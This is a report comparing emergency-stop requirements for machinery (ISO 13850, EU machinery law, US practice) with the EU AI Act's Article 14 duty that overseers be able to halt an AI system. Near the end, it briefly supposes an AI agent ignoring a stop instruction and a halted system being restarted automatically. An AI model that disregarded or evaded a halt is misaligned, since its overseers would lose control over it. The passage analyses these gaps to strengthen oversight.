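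**Choosing the stop category.** If the drum slows at a steady rate, its average speed during the stop is half a turn per second. In a category 0 stop, the drum therefore makes 0.5 × 8 = 4 more turns, and its surface travels about 12.6 metres. In a category 1 stop, it makes 0.5 × 2 = 1 more turn, and its surface travels about 3.1 metres, so it would pull someone's caught sleeve a much shorter distance.

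ISO 13850 permits both categories. The law requires the quickest stop that creates no additional risk, so the designer should choose category 1 unless hard braking causes a new hazard, for example by breaking a coupling or throwing parts out of the drum. The designer would have to test for this with a full load.

Category 1's weakness is that it relies on the drive. Suppose a safety timer cuts the motor's power 2.5 seconds after someone presses the button. If a fault keeps the drive at full speed instead of braking, the drum makes 2.5 turns before the power goes off, then coasts for another 4 turns. It stops after 10.5 seconds, later than it would have with category 0. The designer can reduce this risk by monitoring the speed and cutting the power as soon as the drum fails to slow down. If that takes 0.3 seconds, the worst case falls to 8.3 seconds.

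Another solution is a spring-operated brake that electricity holds open. When the power goes off, the spring closes the brake. If the brake is strong enough, a category 0 stop can also be quick, and it works during a power cut. But the brake adds cost and wears out. ISO 13850 does not recommend one solution over the other, and brake design is outside its scope.

The main power switch would be a poor choice of emergency stop for this machine. IEC 60204-1 allows this switch, which it calls the supply disconnecting device, to serve as an emergency stop if it is easy for the operator to reach, can safely interrupt the motor current, and is red, with any background immediately around it yellow. The Commission's working group regards this as an exception and prefers a normal emergency stop device whenever possible. On the drum, the switch would also cut the supply to the drive and cause the 8-second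 coast the designer wanted to avoid.

**Choosing the devices.** The other decisions could look like this:

| Decision | What the standards fix | What the designer decides for the drum |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A device at each control station, with a possible exception, and wherever else the risk assessment calls for one | One button at the panel and one at the discharge end, both at 1.1 m |
| Type of button | Red, latching, with direct-opening contacts | A mushroom head 40 mm wide with a twist release |
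| Accidental use | Position comes first and a shroud is a last resort | The discharge button goes on the side away from passing trolleys, without a shroud |
| Span of control | The whole machine by default | Both buttons stop the drum and the conveyor, but the dust extractor keeps running so that dust does not build up |
| Reliability | At least level c | Level d, because an injury would be serious and a person could hardly avoid it, even though people are rarely exposed |

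**Wiring the stop.** At level d, designers commonly use two channels, so that a single fault cannot disable the stop. Each button here has two direct-opening contacts, one in each of two separate loops that run through both buttons to a safety relay. Current flows through the loops while the machine runs, which means that a broken wire stops the machine just as a press of the button does. The stop then works as follows:

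1. The worker hits a button. It latches and opens both loops.
2. The safety relay stops the conveyor, orders the drive to brake and starts its timer.
3. The drum comes to rest after about 2 seconds.
4. After 2.5 seconds the relay opens two contactors in series and cuts the motor's power. If the contacts of one contactor have welded together, the other still breaks the circuit.
5. Someone inspects the machine and twists the button to release it. The relay checks that both contactors opened properly. Nothing moves.
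6. The operator presses the start button.

ISO 13850 specifies the outcome of steps 1, 5 and 6 fairly exactly, but it does not prescribe two loops, a safety relay or a 2.5-second timer. Another designer might conclude that people could usually pull free of such a slow drum, which would lower the required level to c. A single channel with well-proven components could then be enough. The two machines would have almost identical red buttons but quite different circuits, and both manufacturers could claim the presumption of conformity for requirement 1.2.4.3 if their risk assessments were sound.

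## Why do manufacturers follow a standard that is voluntary?

The designer of the polishing drum could have ignored ISO 13850 and still produced a lawful machine. But in its review of the regulations that put the Machinery Directive into British law, the UK Government states that most manufacturers choose to follow standards because of the presumption of conformity.

The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Machinery Directive* (2018) found little existing data on how widely manufacturers use harmonised standards, so it relied heavily on surveys and interviews. The 405 respondents were not a statistically representative sample, and the Commission warns that firms tend to favour existing rules because new ones cost them money. With this evidence, it is easier to explain why manufacturers follow the standards than to say which reasons matter most.

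### Less to prove

Suppose a manufacturer wants a white emergency stop button to match the rest of the machine. The law requires the control to be clearly identifiable but does not require it to be red. The manufacturer would have to show, perhaps through user tests, that people in an emergency recognise a white button as the stop. A competitor who fits a red button on a yellow plate, as EN ISO 13850 specifies, does not have to produce such evidence.

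An unusual emergency stop, such as one with a white button, is also unlikely to sell more machines, whereas a better drive or cutting head might sell enough to cover the cost of extra testing and paperwork. Even a small saving on proving compliance can therefore be enough reason to follow the standard for emergency stops.

The main study behind the Commission's evaluation was *Evaluation of Directive 2006/42/EC on Machinery* (Simmonds, Brown and Rentel, 2017), by the consultancy Technopolis. It explains that harmonised standards can save designers time in assessing risks and choosing safety measures, particularly if one standard covers every essential requirement for a product. EN ISO 13850 covers only one requirement, so it saves less time. The drum's designer still had to justify the stop category, the position of the buttons and the reliability level, but not the colour or the latch.

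A manufacturer who departs from a standard can rarely ignore it. Simmonds and colleagues note that standards often define the state of the art, by which authorities judge machines. The maker of the white button would probably still have to read ISO 13850 to show that the alternative is as good.

Some firms also helped write the standards. A firm with an engineer on the committee is less likely to end up with a standard that conflicts with its products. Of the 82 respondents who rated industry's involvement in drafting, 82% called it good or very good. Some respondents added that a few large multinationals dominate the work because they have the time and staff.

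### Inspectors and customers

Authorities use standards when they check products, particularly when the declaration of conformity or the technical file lists one. If the declaration names EN ISO 13850, an inspector can check the emergency stop button and its reset against the standard's clauses. If no standard is listed, the inspector first has to work out how the manufacturer interpreted the law.

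This only helps if an authority inspects the machine. In the Commission's targeted survey, 76% of the 75 people who gave a view saw little or no consistency in the number of checks by authorities. Several respondents to the Technopolis study complained of poor market surveillance. The standard may matter more after a machine injures someone, when the manufacturer has to defend its design.

The evidence that customers give manufacturers a reason to follow harmonised standards is mixed. A declaration that names a familiar standard gives a buyer some idea of what to expect, but some buyers distrust self-assessment and demand an outside certificate as well. According to the European Commission, some German customers want the GS mark, a German safety mark, and some French customers want machines to meet the standards of Apave, a French certification company.

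The system seems to work reasonably well across borders. Only 9% of stakeholders reported that, in the previous five years, another EU country had failed to recognise their product's approval. But this is not all due to standards, because the Directive itself bars member states from obstructing machinery that complies with it.

### Avoiding the notified body

Manufacturers of the 23 categories of machinery in Annex IV, which include various saws, presses and lifting devices, have a more tangible reason to follow standards, because doing so can allow them to self-assess. Notified bodies told Simmonds and colleagues that many manufacturers try to avoid using them because of the cost.

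The study asked 36 companies how they had assessed their machinery over the previous five years:

| Route | Companies that used it | Number of assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment of machinery outside Annex IV | 30 | 2,605 |
| Self-assessment of Annex IV machinery built to harmonised standards | 6 | 328 |
| A notified body examines the technical file and a sample Annex IV machine | 13 | 241 |
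| A notified body approves the quality system for Annex IV machinery | 2 | 70 |

Manufacturers thus carried out about 90% of the assessments themselves. Most of these assessments are not evidence that standards attract manufacturers, because a manufacturer of machinery outside Annex IV can self-assess with or without them. The incentive is visible only in the Annex IV figures. About half of those assessments (328 of 639) were self-assessments, but more than twice as many companies had used an examination by a notified body as had self-assessed.

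Industry associations estimated that 8% of their members' products were self-assessed Annex IV machinery and 14% were machinery that went through a notified body. These figures point to an even smaller role for standards. The samples are small, but they suggest that many manufacturers who could save money by following standards don't or can't.

Manufacturers of Annex IV machinery may still use a notified body because there is demand for outside certificates, or because no standard covers their machine or all its risks. In January 2016, only 37 of the 666 machine-specific standards on the official list dealt with Annex IV machinery. Following EN ISO 13850 alone can never remove the need for a notified body, since it covers a single requirement. From January 2027, products in Part A of Annex I to the 2023 Regulation will always need a notified body, so their manufacturers will no longer have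 avoiding one as an incentive to follow standards.

Self-assessment is the cheaper route, and it does not appear to lead to more dangerous machines. When 13 member states jointly inspected chain saws and vehicle servicing lifts, both of which are in Annex IV, they found significantly more technical faults in the products that notified bodies had examined. All the products without technical faults were self-assessed. Even so, 49% of survey respondents called notified bodies' examinations very effective at protecting users, against 41% for self-assessment of Annex IV machinery under harmonised standards.

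This result favours standards, because a manufacturer may self-assess an Annex IV product only by following them in full. But it covers only two kinds of product, and the firms chose their own routes, so those that needed a notified body may have been the ones with unusual designs. One respondent to the Technopolis study suggested that notified bodies now see so few machines that they lose experience, which could also explain the result.

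### Ready-made parts and machine-specific standards

A machine builder can also avoid design work by buying a finished emergency stop button made to EN 60947-5-5, which the European Commission lists as a harmonised standard. The component maker designs the latch and contacts once for all its customers.

This incentive is hard to quantify, but a firm that builds twenty machines a year has little reason to develop its own latch. It would have to pay for the design and tests, and the result would probably work no better than a latch from a catalogue.

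Machine-specific (type-C) standards may be even more important. In May 2016, the Official Journal listed 761 harmonised standards for the Machinery Directive, of which 655 were type C, 105 were type B and one was type A. According to Simmonds and colleagues, a type-B standard such as EN ISO 13850 gives the presumption of conformity only if a type-C standard or the manufacturer's own risk assessment shows that the type-B solution is adequate for the machine.

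When a type-C standard refers to ISO 13850 for the emergency stop, its committee has already decided to use ISO 13850. A manufacturer of packaging machines, say, buys the standard for packaging machines and gets the emergency stop rules with it. It may never consciously decide to follow ISO 13850. Up to 655 type-C standards could bring in ISO 13850 this way, although some of them cover portable chain saws and other machines that are exempt from the emergency stop requirement.

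### Three unusual stop devices

The Machinery Working Group's paper of November 2014 shows what happens when a manufacturer departs from the usual design. The group includes national authorities, standards bodies, notified bodies, industry associations, trade unions and consumer associations. Its guidance is not law, and the European Commission stresses in its Guide that only the Directive and the national texts implementing it are binding. But a manufacturer would be unwise to ignore the group's guidance, because the Guide incorporates its key decisions and the authorities that inspect machines help make them.

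The group rejected the flap stop, a device found on some bench drills, because its red button does nothing when the yellow flap is open. The colours make this fault worse, because people have learned to trust a red button on a yellow background and may waste time hitting it. Most of these devices came from outside the EU. The group's picture of the device comes from a Danish document with a 2005 reference number, which suggests that authorities knew of the problem about nine years before the group approved its paper.

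There was no standard yet for protective collars, the raised rings around some buttons, so the group worked from the legal requirement that the control be quickly accessible. A collar must not impair access to the button or have sharp edges or rough surfaces that could injure someone.

The group objected to full collars in principle but allowed a manufacturer to use one if testing showed that it was suitable. This was sensible, since a low, wide ring might hardly get in the way. But until the proposed amendment to EN ISO 13850 supplied a test method, manufacturers had to devise their own test and hope that the authorities would accept it.

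The 2015 edition closed at least part of this gap, since its rules on shrouds include both of the group's conditions. It is less clear whether the final text includes the proposed test method. Without an agreed method, two manufacturers could still disagree about whether the same ring makes a button harder to operate. The new rules gained legal effect when the European Commission cited the 2015 edition on 13 May 2016, eighteen months after the group approved its paper.

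EN 60204-1 expressly permits an unusual design in which the main power switch (the supply disconnector) also serves as the emergency stop, provided that the switch is easy to reach, has the required colours and can switch off a running motor. Suitable types include switch-disconnectors rated for motor loads and circuit-breakers suitable for isolation. A plain disconnector qualifies only if an auxiliary contact always interrupts the load before the main contacts open.

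The working group accepted this only as an exception and didn't explain why it preferred a normal emergency stop device. Perhaps the group thought turning a handle takes longer than hitting a button, or that a machine often has only one main switch, which may be far from the danger. As with the drum, cutting the whole supply can also disable electrical braking.

The group was asking for more than the standard requires. A manufacturer whose disconnector meets EN 60204-1 can still rely on that standard, and the authorities would have to show that the machine fails to meet the law itself. In practice, adding a button may be cheaper than disputing the point with the authorities.

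In all three cases, officials read the law and the standards together. They could reject a device that looked right using the law alone. They also drew provisional rules for collars from it while the standards committee was still working. For the disconnector, a standard had already resolved the technical question, and the group added only a preference. Most emergency stop designs need no such discussion because the standard settles them, so officials can concentrate on unusual ones.

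### The costs of following standards

Manufacturers usually have to buy the standards they use. In the Commission's consultation, 42% of 249 respondents said the cost of finding and buying them was a particular problem for small and medium-sized firms. Some British firms called it prohibitive, according to the UK Government. Most of the EU's machinery manufacturers are small, with about 63% having fewer than ten workers.

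The cost of buying standards grows when one refers to others, as ISO 13850 does. Even the builder of a simple electric machine may need to buy four documents, on the stop function, risk assessment, electrical equipment and reliability, as well as the standard for the machine itself.

Firms must then keep up with revisions. In early 2016, CEN was producing about 20 new or revised machinery standards every three months, or roughly a tenth of the list each year. The time firms have to switch to a new edition varies widely. The 2008 edition of EN ISO 13850 lost its presumption of conformity on 31 May 2016, just 18 days after the Commission cited its successor, although CEN had approved the new text eight months earlier. By contrast, the 2015 edition of EN ISO 13849-1 keeps its presumption until May 2027, three years after the Commission cited the 2023 edition.

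Editions are easy to confuse. The working group's own paper refers to the 2006 edition of EN ISO 13850, but the Commission's list shows only the 2008 reissue as giving the presumption of conformity at the time. The discrepancy made no practical difference because the two editions had the same technical content.

A more serious danger is that manufacturers follow standards without thinking. Some respondents told Simmonds and colleagues that firms look at only one harmonised standard when their product needs several. Others thought that self-assessment and weak surveillance encouraged firms to do the minimum, "just to meet the bureaucratic aspect" of the Directive.

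Suppose the drum's designer had copied the stop circuit from an earlier, much lighter machine that coasted to rest in half a second. A category 0 stop was fine for that machine, but the drum would turn for 8 seconds instead of 2. The button would still be red, latch properly and sit at the recommended height, so an inspector who looked only at the button would find nothing wrong. Copying tends to preserve the visible parts of a design, but the parts that depend on the risk assessment may not suit the new machine.

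Sometimes there is no suitable standard to follow. One respondent said that coverage is low for some machines that sell in small numbers or at low prices, so their manufacturers must interpret the essential requirements themselves. The standard for a similar machine may contain good ideas, but it gives no presumption of conformity for a product outside its scope.

A standard can also be inadequate for the machines it covers. Simmonds and colleagues identified 21 formal objections to machinery standards over nine years, equivalent to about 3% of the total. The standards they list do not include EN ISO 13850. Most objections led to an amendment or a published warning. The standards body withdrew only one standard, for wood chippers, without planning a revision. CEN and CENELEC told the researchers that accidents trigger many of these objections, and discussions can then take years. Meanwhile,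 manufacturers may keep building to the faulty standard unless their own risk assessments reveal the problem.

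## Did harmonised standards make emergency stops universal, or were they already common?

Manufacturers have good reasons to follow ISO 13850, but many might have fitted emergency stops without it. Germany had a standard for emergency stop push-buttons in October 1986, almost three years before the first Machinery Directive, so harmonised standards did not introduce the device. They may have put it on more machines, and they may have made it look and behave the same across machines. The evidence for a common design is much better than the evidence for wider use.

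### What "universal" can mean

EU law requires emergency stops on machines, except hand-held ones and those on which a stop would not reduce the risk, so they can be "universal" only among machines that need them.

Harmonised standards also mainly affect new machines, because manufacturers use them when designing a machine for sale. The machine may then stay in a workshop for decades. *National Machine Guarding Program* (Parker, Yamin and colleagues, 2015) reports on an inspection of 2,632 metalworking machines in 221 small American firms in 2012 and 2013. The inspectors could establish the age of 43% of the machines. These were 22 years old on average, and the oldest was 83. If European workshops were similar, many of their machines at that time predated the Machinery Directive's duties, which began in 1993.

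"Universal" can also mean that emergency stops share a design wherever they are fitted. A worker who moves from a bottling plant in Spain to a sawmill in Finland will probably recognise the emergency stop at once, even if some of the sawmill's machines don't have one. A standard could make emergency stops universal in this sense without increasing the number of machines that have them.

### The case for the standards

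Before 1993, a manufacturer who sold machines across Europe faced separate national rules. The Directive replaced them with one set of requirements, and EN 418 offered one way to meet the requirement on emergency stops, so a switch manufacturer could now design one button for the whole market. The German edition of EN 418 is dated January 1993, the month in which member states had to start applying the Directive (DIN, 1993).

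The component standard strengthened this effect. IEC (1997) sets out tests of a button's endurance, its resistance to shock and vibration, and its latching and reset. Once most buttons in suppliers' catalogues have passed these tests, inspectors and workers get used to them, and an unusual button becomes hard to sell even if it is lawful.

The flap stop seems to fit this account because most of these devices came from outside the EU, but manufacturers there may just make more of the cheap bench drills that have one.

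Harmonised standards explain why emergency stops share a common design better than they explain why machines have them at all. The Directive required every manufacturer to fit one, including those who did not follow the standards. Without the standards, the Directive might still have led to almost as many emergency stops, but in more varied designs.

### German standards before the Directive

DIN (1973) published VDE 0113, a standard on the electrical equipment of manufacturing and processing machines. The push-button standard from DIN (1986) belongs to a series on low-voltage switchgear. It is three pages long because it adds requirements for emergency stops to the general ones for control switches.

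Committees rarely write requirements for a component that nobody sells, so by 1986 German switch manufacturers were probably already selling emergency stop buttons to enough customers to make common rules worthwhile. The 1986 standard and the German edition of EN 418 also both use the term "NOT-AUS" ("emergency off") in their titles, which suggests some continuity.

None of this shows how many German machines had an emergency stop in 1986, because a standard can describe a device that every factory uses or one that only careful manufacturers fit. The same caution applies to early editions of IEC 204-1, the forerunner of IEC 60204-1, and to British practice. Comparing the clauses of these earlier standards with EN 418 would show how much the European committee added and how much it took over.

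### The employers' duty

In November 1989, five months after the Machinery Directive, the Council of the European Communities adopted a separate law on equipment that people use at work. *Council Directive 89/655/EEC* (1989) puts its duties on employers and requires an emergency stop device "where appropriate", depending on the equipment's hazards and normal stopping time.

The employers' Directive covers machines that the Machinery Directive does not. If workers were already using a machine at the end of 1992, the employer had four years to bring it up to the minimum requirements. The 2009 law that replaced the employers' Directive keeps the same cut-off date.

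The manufacturer of a 1978 lathe had no duties under the Machinery Directive, but a workshop that owned one had to decide by the end of 1996 whether the lathe needed an emergency stop. If it did, an electrician might have added a latching red button from a catalogue. The lathe would then have an emergency stop because of the employers' Directive, with a button whose design came from the standards.

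The employers' Directive did not require that button. It gives no presumption of conformity to products built to standards, and it does not mention latching or the colour red. It requires controls that affect safety to be visible and identifiable, and it allows a machine to restart after any stop only by deliberate action on a control. A spring-loaded black button might have met these rules if people could identify it easily and the machine did not restart by itself.

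New equipment that employers provide must also comply with any other relevant Community directive, which gives manufacturers another reason to comply with the Machinery Directive. An emergency stop on a machine from 1995 may therefore result from the manufacturer's duty, the employer's duty or both.

The dates make it even harder to separate the causes:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1973 | Germany has a standard on the electrical equipment of machines |
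| October 1986 | Germany has a standard on emergency stop push-buttons |
| June 1989 | The Council adopts the first Machinery Directive |
| November 1989 | The Council adopts the employers' Directive |
| 1992 | EN 418 appears |
| 1 January 1993 | Member states must apply the Machinery Directive, and employers' duties begin for newly provided equipment |
| End of 1994 | Most machinery can no longer rely on the old national rules |
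| End of 1996 | Employers must have brought older equipment up to the minimum requirements |
| 1997 | The component standard for latching emergency stop devices appears |

Emergency stops existed before harmonised standards, so the standards cannot be their origin. The standards' later influence is hard to judge from timing, because the standard and both legal duties arrived within about a year of each other. Even if a survey found a sharp rise in emergency stops between 1993 and 1996, the date alone would not show what caused it.

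### The United States

American factories use much the same emergency stops without an EU-style presumption of conformity. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, has no comprehensive rule on emergency stops, but according to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, it has rules for particular equipment, such as rubber mills, mechanical power presses and paper mill conveyors. OSHA can also use the General Duty Clause, which requires employers to protect workers from recognised serious hazards.

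A consultant asked OSHA whether an emergency stop had to be a mushroom-headed button or could also be a pull cord. OSHA (1999) replied that, apart from a few machine-specific standards, it neither specifically allows nor disallows particular designs. It judges each device by the equipment and its use. If a badly designed or installed device could cause serious injury, OSHA may cite the employer under the General Duty Clause.

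OSHA (1996) told a Canadian engineer that US federal rules require emergency stop bars, buttons and switches on hazardous machines to be red, although they don't need the word "push". The answer relies on OSHA's *Safety color code for marking physical hazards* (1974), which is fifteen years older than the Machinery Directive. OSHA has amended that regulation several times, however, so the rule on emergency stops may be newer. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Control Identification* also requires red emergency stops on power presses.

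The yellow background comes from NFPA 79, a voluntary standard on the electrical equipment of industrial machinery. The publisher J. J. Keller cites the standard in advising employers to put yellow behind red emergency stops. Keller also recommends a manual reset, easy access and, on some conveyors, a stop cable along the full length. These recommendations are largely consistent with European practice. *Machine Safety*, an article in the trade magazine Control Engineering, describes red on yellow as reserved worldwide for emergency stops.

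The National Fire Protection Association traces NFPA 79 to an electrical standard that the machine tool industry wrote in September 1941, and first officially adopted its own version in 1962 (NFPA, 1997). This history shows that an industry can agree on common electrical rules for its machines without anything like the New Approach. It does not show when American machines first had emergency stops, because NFPA's account of these early years does not mention them and the committee deals mainly with electric shock and fire.

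Following such a standard brings less legal certainty in the US than in the EU. When a British machine builder asked whether guards built to European standards would be acceptable, OSHA (2005) answered that employers could use them, but that only its own standards gave assurance of compliance. Its test is whether the guard protects the worker. OSHA's letter concerns guards, but it shows that a European design can be used in the US without the presumption of conformity it has in the EU.

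Something else must therefore encourage American manufacturers to use a common design, and large customers and insurers are likely candidates. The committee behind the 1997 edition of NFPA 79 included engineers from General Motors, a Ford subsidiary and an insurer's research company. A car maker can make a voluntary standard binding by putting it in a purchase contract. Oregon OSHA says it can also use the state's general duty provisions to enforce the ANSI B11 machinery standards when no specific rule covers a recognised industry hazard.

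In the American audit, inspectors credited a safeguard only if it was present, gave enough protection and complied with the applicable standards. Firms scored 83% on average for "operational controls and emergency stops". That figure combines several kinds of control, so it is not the share of machines with a good emergency stop. The firms had also volunteered, and may have been more careful than others. Parker and colleagues note that an earlier study in Minnesota often found machines without emergency stops. These findings suggest that emergency stops were common in small American workshops but far from universal.

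The United States is an imperfect comparison, however. According to the NFPA, the 1991, 1994 and 1997 editions of NFPA 79 contain more references to international standards and reflect efforts at harmonisation. American manufacturers who export to Europe also need a European design anyway, and it may be cheaper to use it at home too. The comparison therefore shows that emergency stops can become common without a presumption of conformity, but not that the American device would look the same today if Europe had never standardised its own.

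The two systems may differ more in how well a machine stops than in how its stop button looks. Oregon has no rule requiring motor brakes on metalworking and woodworking machines that coast for a long time, though an inspector could still use the general duty clause. In the EU, the maker of the polishing drum would have to justify letting it coast when the drive could brake it.

### A duty without a standard

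If harmonised standards produce a common design, designs should vary more for a duty in the same annex that has no standard. One example is the duty in requirement 1.2.4.3 to trigger safeguard movements where necessary, which ISO 13850 does not cover.

No safeguard movement is as familiar as the red button. One machine may reverse its rollers to free a trapped hand, while another may need to lift a tool or only stop. These movements have no standard, so their variety is roughly what one would expect if standards create uniformity. But machines also trap people in different ways, and a movement that helps at a pair of rollers may be useless on a lathe. The committee may have left these movements out because no single solution would work, in which case the missing standard is a result of the variety rather than its cause.

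Protective collars are a fairer comparison because they surround the same kind of button on very different machines. Before the 2015 edition of ISO 13850 restricted them, manufacturers had only the law and some cautious guidance to follow. If standards make designs more uniform, collars should be rarer and more alike on construction machines built after 2015 than on older ones. Photographs of a few hundred machines could be used to check this.

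### Which effects hold up

Most likely, engineers developed the emergency stop, the two Directives of 1989 made it compulsory on many more machines, and the standards made it uniform. The standards' role is clearest in details that the law did not specify, such as the yellow background and the minimum reliability level. Even for these details, European standards may have spread a design that was already becoming the norm, as the German push-button standard and the American colour rule suggest.

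The number of emergency stops the standards added is unknown. A good estimate would need figures from before 1993 and a count of machines by country and year of manufacture that records which stops employers added later. The Commission's evaluation of the Machinery Directive cannot provide such an estimate.

In the American audit, the score for equipment safeguards fell by about half a percentage point for each year of a machine's age, or about ten points over twenty years. Newer designs may be safer, or older machines may have lost safeguards through wear and neglect. Since these were American workplaces, any improvement in design could also have come from rules other than the EU's.

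Adding safeguards to old machines seems difficult. Parker, Yamin and colleagues (2016), in *Findings From the National Machine Guarding Program*, followed 160 of the audited firms for a year while insurance consultants advised them. The average overall machine score rose from 73% to 79%, although there was no control group. Safeguards improved slightly on every class of machine except milling, drilling and boring machines, which were also the oldest. Europe's employers may have had the same difficulty before their 1996 deadline, so fewer old machines may have received an emergency stop than the law required.

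It is also unclear how many injuries a uniform design prevented. Several studies link poor machine guarding to injuries, but Parker and colleagues criticise them for measuring the guarding badly or not at all. A familiar red button should save time in an emergency, but measuring the benefit would require accident records that include whether someone tried to stop the machine and how.

### Conditions that helped

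However much harmonised standards did to spread emergency stops, this duty was easier to standardise than another might have been. At least five conditions helped, and it is worth checking whether they also hold for AI before expecting the same result from the AI Act.

People agreed on the hazard because a worker, a manufacturer and an inspector can all see that a moving roller may pull in a hand, and why it should stop. That agreement makes it easier for groups with different interests to write a standard together. In the preamble to *Council Directive 89/392/EEC* (1989), the first Machinery Directive, the Council of the European Communities called for both employers and employees to contribute effectively to standardisation.

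For most machines, engineers also knew what a safe state was. The 1989 employers' Directive requires each workstation to have a control that stops some or all of the equipment so that it is "in a safe state". The Directive does not define the term, but it also requires the energy supply to the actuators to be off once the dangerous parts have stopped. A stationary machine without power is usually safe. Where it is not, as with the magnetic chuck, the designer has to find another solution. ISO 13850 succeeded partly because it left the hardest of these cases to the risk assessment or to other standards.

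Two laboratories that subject the same button to the same shocks and thousands of presses should agree on whether its latch passes. Even so, the 2026 edition of the component standard from IEC (2026) revises the latch test, nearly thirty years after the first edition. It also adds requirements for buttons that change colour to show whether they are active. Unplugged robot pendants had already made inactive buttons a familiar problem. Designs still differ most in whether they cut the drum's power at once or brake it first, a choice that is much harder to turn into a standard test.

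Emergency stop components are cheap compared with most of the machines that use them, and the same button fits thousands of designs, while a guard often has to fit one particular machine. This may help explain why the American firms scored 83% for controls and emergency stops but only 67% for safeguards at the point of operation, where the tool meets the workpiece. Cost cannot be the whole explanation, though, because guards on belts, gears and similar parts scored 92%.

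Finally, the committees could codify existing practice. For EN 418, they could start from emergency stop buttons that German manufacturers already made to a national standard. They had to choose between known solutions and remove inconsistencies, which is far easier than inventing a safety device under a legal deadline.

One successful case cannot show which of these conditions were essential. Collars offer a hint. They were cheap and already in use, and everyone understood the danger of a blocked button, but manufacturers still lacked an agreed test in 2014.

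## What does the EU AI Act require about stopping an AI system?

The AI Act's rule on stopping is the last of five items in one paragraph of Article 14, which deals with human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page on its AI Act website, gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The rule is much shorter than machinery requirement 1.2.4.3 and specifies much less.

### From oversight to a stop button

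Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, the party that develops it and puts it on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Stopping an AI system in time to protect fundamental rights is harder than stopping a machine in time to prevent an injury. Someone standing at a press can often see the danger in time to hit the stop button. If a recruitment system ranks women below equally qualified men, the person overseeing it may need months of statistics to notice, and by then many applicants have missed out on jobs.

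The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the overseers to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or "a similar procedure" that lets it halt in a safe state

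The last item, Article 14(4)(e), is the AI stop duty. Like the other four, it applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". The AI Act lists no exceptions to this duty, whereas machinery law lists two for the emergency stop. A provider who wants to leave out a stop therefore has to argue under a general test that the oversight is commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

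That argument is easiest to make for systems that only give advice. If a tool suggests which benefit claims to investigate, a caseworker can ignore a bad suggestion without halting the tool. But if the tool repeats a mistake in thousands of cases, halting it is safer than relying on every caseworker to notice. A system that controls the pressure in a gas network acts before anyone can disregard its output, so its overseers need a way to interrupt it.

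The wording also leaves some doubt about whether every system needs a way to halt. The phrase about the stop button may apply to both "intervene" and "interrupt", or only to "interrupt". On the second reading, a provider could let overseers adjust a system or take over a decision without giving them a way to halt it. That would be a poor result for a system that can do harm quickly, and the article's purpose supports the first reading. No court has had reason to decide, because the duty does not apply yet.

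The button is only an example, so a typed command or the withdrawal of the system's access rights might also count as a "similar procedure". The AI Act does not limit the number of steps, whereas ISO 13850 deals with a function that a person starts with a single action.

### Who has to supply the stop

A machine's manufacturer must fit the emergency stop, but Article 14(3) gives an AI provider two options, which it can combine. The provider can build an oversight measure into the system, when technically feasible, or identify one for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to put in place. On its face, this lets a provider deliver software without a stop command and tell the deployer how to disconnect it.

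Article 14 does not rank the two options, whereas machinery law requires a manufacturer to remove hazards by design first, then add safeguards, and only then warn users about the risks that remain. Article 9 of the AI Act, on risk management, has a similar order, so a provider who left out a stop that was easy to build would have trouble defending the choice. Still, some measures belong with the deployer. For example, only the hospital can arrange for nurses to take over when triage software goes down.

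The legislators wrote a more exact rule for one particular practice, remote biometric identification (such as recognising faces in a crowd), than for stopping an AI system. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The EU or a member state can waive this rule by law for the police and for migration, border and asylum authorities if it considers the rule disproportionate.

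### The two laws side by side

| Point | Machinery requirement 1.2.4.3 | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| What must exist | One or more emergency stop devices | A stop button or similar procedure, or perhaps only a way to intervene |
| Exceptions | Two, both listed | None listed, but only "as appropriate and proportionate" |
| Who supplies it | The manufacturer | The provider, or the deployer following the provider's plan |
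| Aim | Avert actual or impending danger | Prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| The control | Clearly identifiable, clearly visible and quickly accessible | Appropriate human-machine interface tools |
| Speed | As quickly as possible | No rule |
| Result | The hazardous process stops without additional risks | The system halts in a safe state |
| Further protective action | Safeguard movements where necessary | No rule, unless the safe state requires it |
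| After the stop | The command holds until someone deliberately releases it | No rule |
| Restart | Releasing the device only permits it | No rule |
| Availability | At all times, in every operating mode | Effective oversight while the system is in use |
| Other safeguards | The stop backs them up and does not replace them | Oversight matters most for risks that remain despite other requirements |

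Half of the ten rules in requirement 1.2.4.3 prescribe part of the device's design. The AI stop duty instead prescribes a result, that the system halts in a safe state, and names one device as an example. Neither the AI Act nor the 2023 machinery Regulation defines "safe state".

Machinery law requires the fastest safe stop, but Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act sets no speed for the stop. A procedure that halts a system by the next morning might satisfy its wording. The general duty of effective oversight should rule this out for a system that acts within seconds, although an authority would have to make that case for each system.

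**Accessibility.** EU machinery law requires a stop button to be quickly accessible as well as visible. It also requires all controls to be positioned so that people can operate them without hesitation, loss of time or ambiguity. The Machinery Working Group objected to full collars around stop buttons based on the words "quickly accessible" alone. If an inspector finds an AI system's stop command three menus deep, the only word in the AI Act they could cite against it is "effectively".

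Machinery law gives stop controls priority, and nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command. The AI Act has no such ranking. This could matter for an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps by itself. If one person tells the agent to stop and another tells it to finish the task, Article 14 does not specify which instruction takes priority. An agent that simply ignored the stop instruction would presumably fail to comply with Article 14, since the stop procedure has to allow the system to halt.

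The AI Act does not specify how long a halt must last, whereas machinery law forbids a machine from restarting by itself after someone stops it. Unlike a machine with a latched stop button, software often restarts by itself. Many servers run a program that restarts other programs when they crash. If an overseer halts an AI system and this program treats the halt as a crash, the system could be running again seconds later.

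Article 14 does require more of the person at the controls than machinery law does. Someone pressing an emergency stop need not weigh its effects first, but an AI overseer has to understand the system and interpret its output before deciding whether to step in. Anyone within reach of a machine's emergency stop can usually press it, including a colleague of the person in danger. Article 14 gives the ability to halt an AI system only to the people the deployer has assigned to oversee it, so a job applicant whom the system is treating unfairly cannot stop it.

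### The deployer's duty to suspend use

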